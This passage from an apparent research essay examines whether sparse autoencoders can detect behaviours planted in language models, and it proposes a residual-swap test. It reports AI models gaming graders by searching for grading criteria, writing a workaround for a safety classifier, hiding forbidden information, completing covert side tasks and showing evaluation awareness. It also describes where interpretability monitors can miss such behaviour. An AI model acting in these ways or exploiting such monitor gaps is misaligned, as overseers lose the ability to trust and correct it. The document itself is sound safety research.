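Large effects take few prompts to detect. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 15% from 2% at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 70 prompts for each combination. Distinguishing 3% from 2% would take about 3,800. With 500 per combination, the 37-point interaction has a margin of error of about 6 points. On the log-odds scale the interaction is 0.45 with a margin of about 0.75, so it could be zero. (These figures treat the four rates as independent samples.)

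The number of planted behaviours limits what the test can show more than the number of prompts does. Suppose researchers tested 14 behaviours and the SAE captured all of them. If those behaviours were a random sample of the ones that matter, up to 19% of the behaviours that matter could still be mainly in the residual, at 95% confidence. Using more prompts for the same 14 behaviours would not reduce this figure.

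### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Many suitable models already exist. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or hard-coding the answers to programming tests. They varied the training method to produce 56 models, which they also trained not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

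With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many opening passages for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Their best example was a model sceptical of AI regulation. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government helped the agent succeed in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With several other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15.

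The poor average could have causes other than behaviours hidden in the residual. The SAE tool showed the agent latents from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered some of the behaviours. One model, for instance, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that read the model's internals helped the agent discover this. In another case, the SAE found latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to work out that the model was hard-coding answers.

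The SAEs were a further disadvantage. Goodfire had released them for the ordinary Llama model about a year earlier, so their training couldn't have included anything that the planting added. The tool also discarded tokens whose active latents had no common theme, on the assumption that they were noise, but a behaviour that the dictionary represents badly might produce the same pattern. In their detailed description of the tool, Sheshadri and colleagues don't report how much of the activations the SAEs left unexplained.

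Other work shows that latents can reveal a planted secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word with the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model into predicted tokens, and also with SAEs, so the SAE reconstruction must have contained enough to identify the word. But the model needed the word for every hint, which made it an easier target than a behaviour that is almost always inactive. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added models whose secret is the user's gender and models that follow an encoded instruction in the prompt.

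*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to a matched-run design. Its method gives identical triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and selects the latents whose activity differs most. This holds the text constant, as our control model does. However, the method compares only latents, so it misses any difference that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares types of SAE for finding backdoors and acknowledges a related limitation, that an SAE can identify a backdoor's features only if they form coherent directions.

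No published study appears to have run the full test, which swaps residuals between triggered and untriggered runs. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, and SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B are public, so researchers would mainly have to write the matched prompts and train a control model for each behaviour.

### Feature decompositions in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they publish a system card, which reports on its abilities and safety. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic described SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how such tools are used at scale. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and found latents for a list of concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness.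 It then flagged training transcripts in which one of these latents exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. An automated system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception, and people read the most concerning ones.

The method found real problems. In one transcript, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. In a separate investigation, the model wrote a workaround for a safety classifier, and latents for evasion and secrecy were active although the text mentioned neither. These cases support the idea that consequential behaviour involves prominent features. They can't show how often such behaviour occurs without them, because flagging by latents only finds behaviour for which the dictionary has latents. Anthropic reports that relevant latents were "often"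 active during rule-breaking it found in other ways, but gives no rate.

Anthropic also drew a conclusion from the absence of active latents. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. Latents for cheating became active only once the answer appeared, and the model then hid what it had seen. Their later activity makes an accident plausible, because it shows that the SAE could represent cheating in this context. But the strength of this kind of inference depends on what the SAE misses, and the card's list of interpretability methods doesn't give the SAE's width, L0 or reconstruction error.

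A simple addition would be to apply the same 99th-percentile rule to the squared length of each transcript's average residual. This could flag transcripts that no latent flagged.

Later cards make coverage more important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes the analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, where they help determine how far to trust the tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

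For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, meaning that the tools connected awareness of being tested to something the model did. The essay criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. At the low end of the scale, a score of 1 means that the state is absent from the tools' readouts, but the model could still have it if the tools miss it.

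Newer tools also have residuals. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The training score is the similarity between the reconstruction and the original, so the unexplained share is easy to calculate. Researchers could run the same exchange test with text descriptions in place of latents to see whether a planted behaviour survives translation into words and back.

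### Limits of the test

Planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that develop naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable set of a model's representations, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely. Anthropic had difficulty tracing changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour during training to particular internal representations, which supports this concern. An SAE could therefore pass the test and still miss natural behaviours.

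The test could also be biased against the method. If researchers train the SAE before planting the behaviour, the SAE may miss it only because the behaviour didn't exist during training. Running the test with two SAEs, one trained on the original model and one on the model with the planted behaviour, would show how much the timing affects the result.

The result also applies only to the layer tested. A planted behaviour could be in the residual at one layer and in a clearly labelled latent a few layers later, as information about plural subjects apparently was in the grammar experiments on Gemma 2 2B. To conclude that a behaviour would go unseen, researchers would have to repeat the test at every layer the monitor reads.

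Finally, the exchange requires someone who knows the trigger. It can show that an SAE would represent a behaviour once the behaviour is active, but it doesn't help anyone activate an unknown behaviour. If a trigger appeared once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, auditors would need about 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In theory, there could also be backdoors that no efficient test can find.
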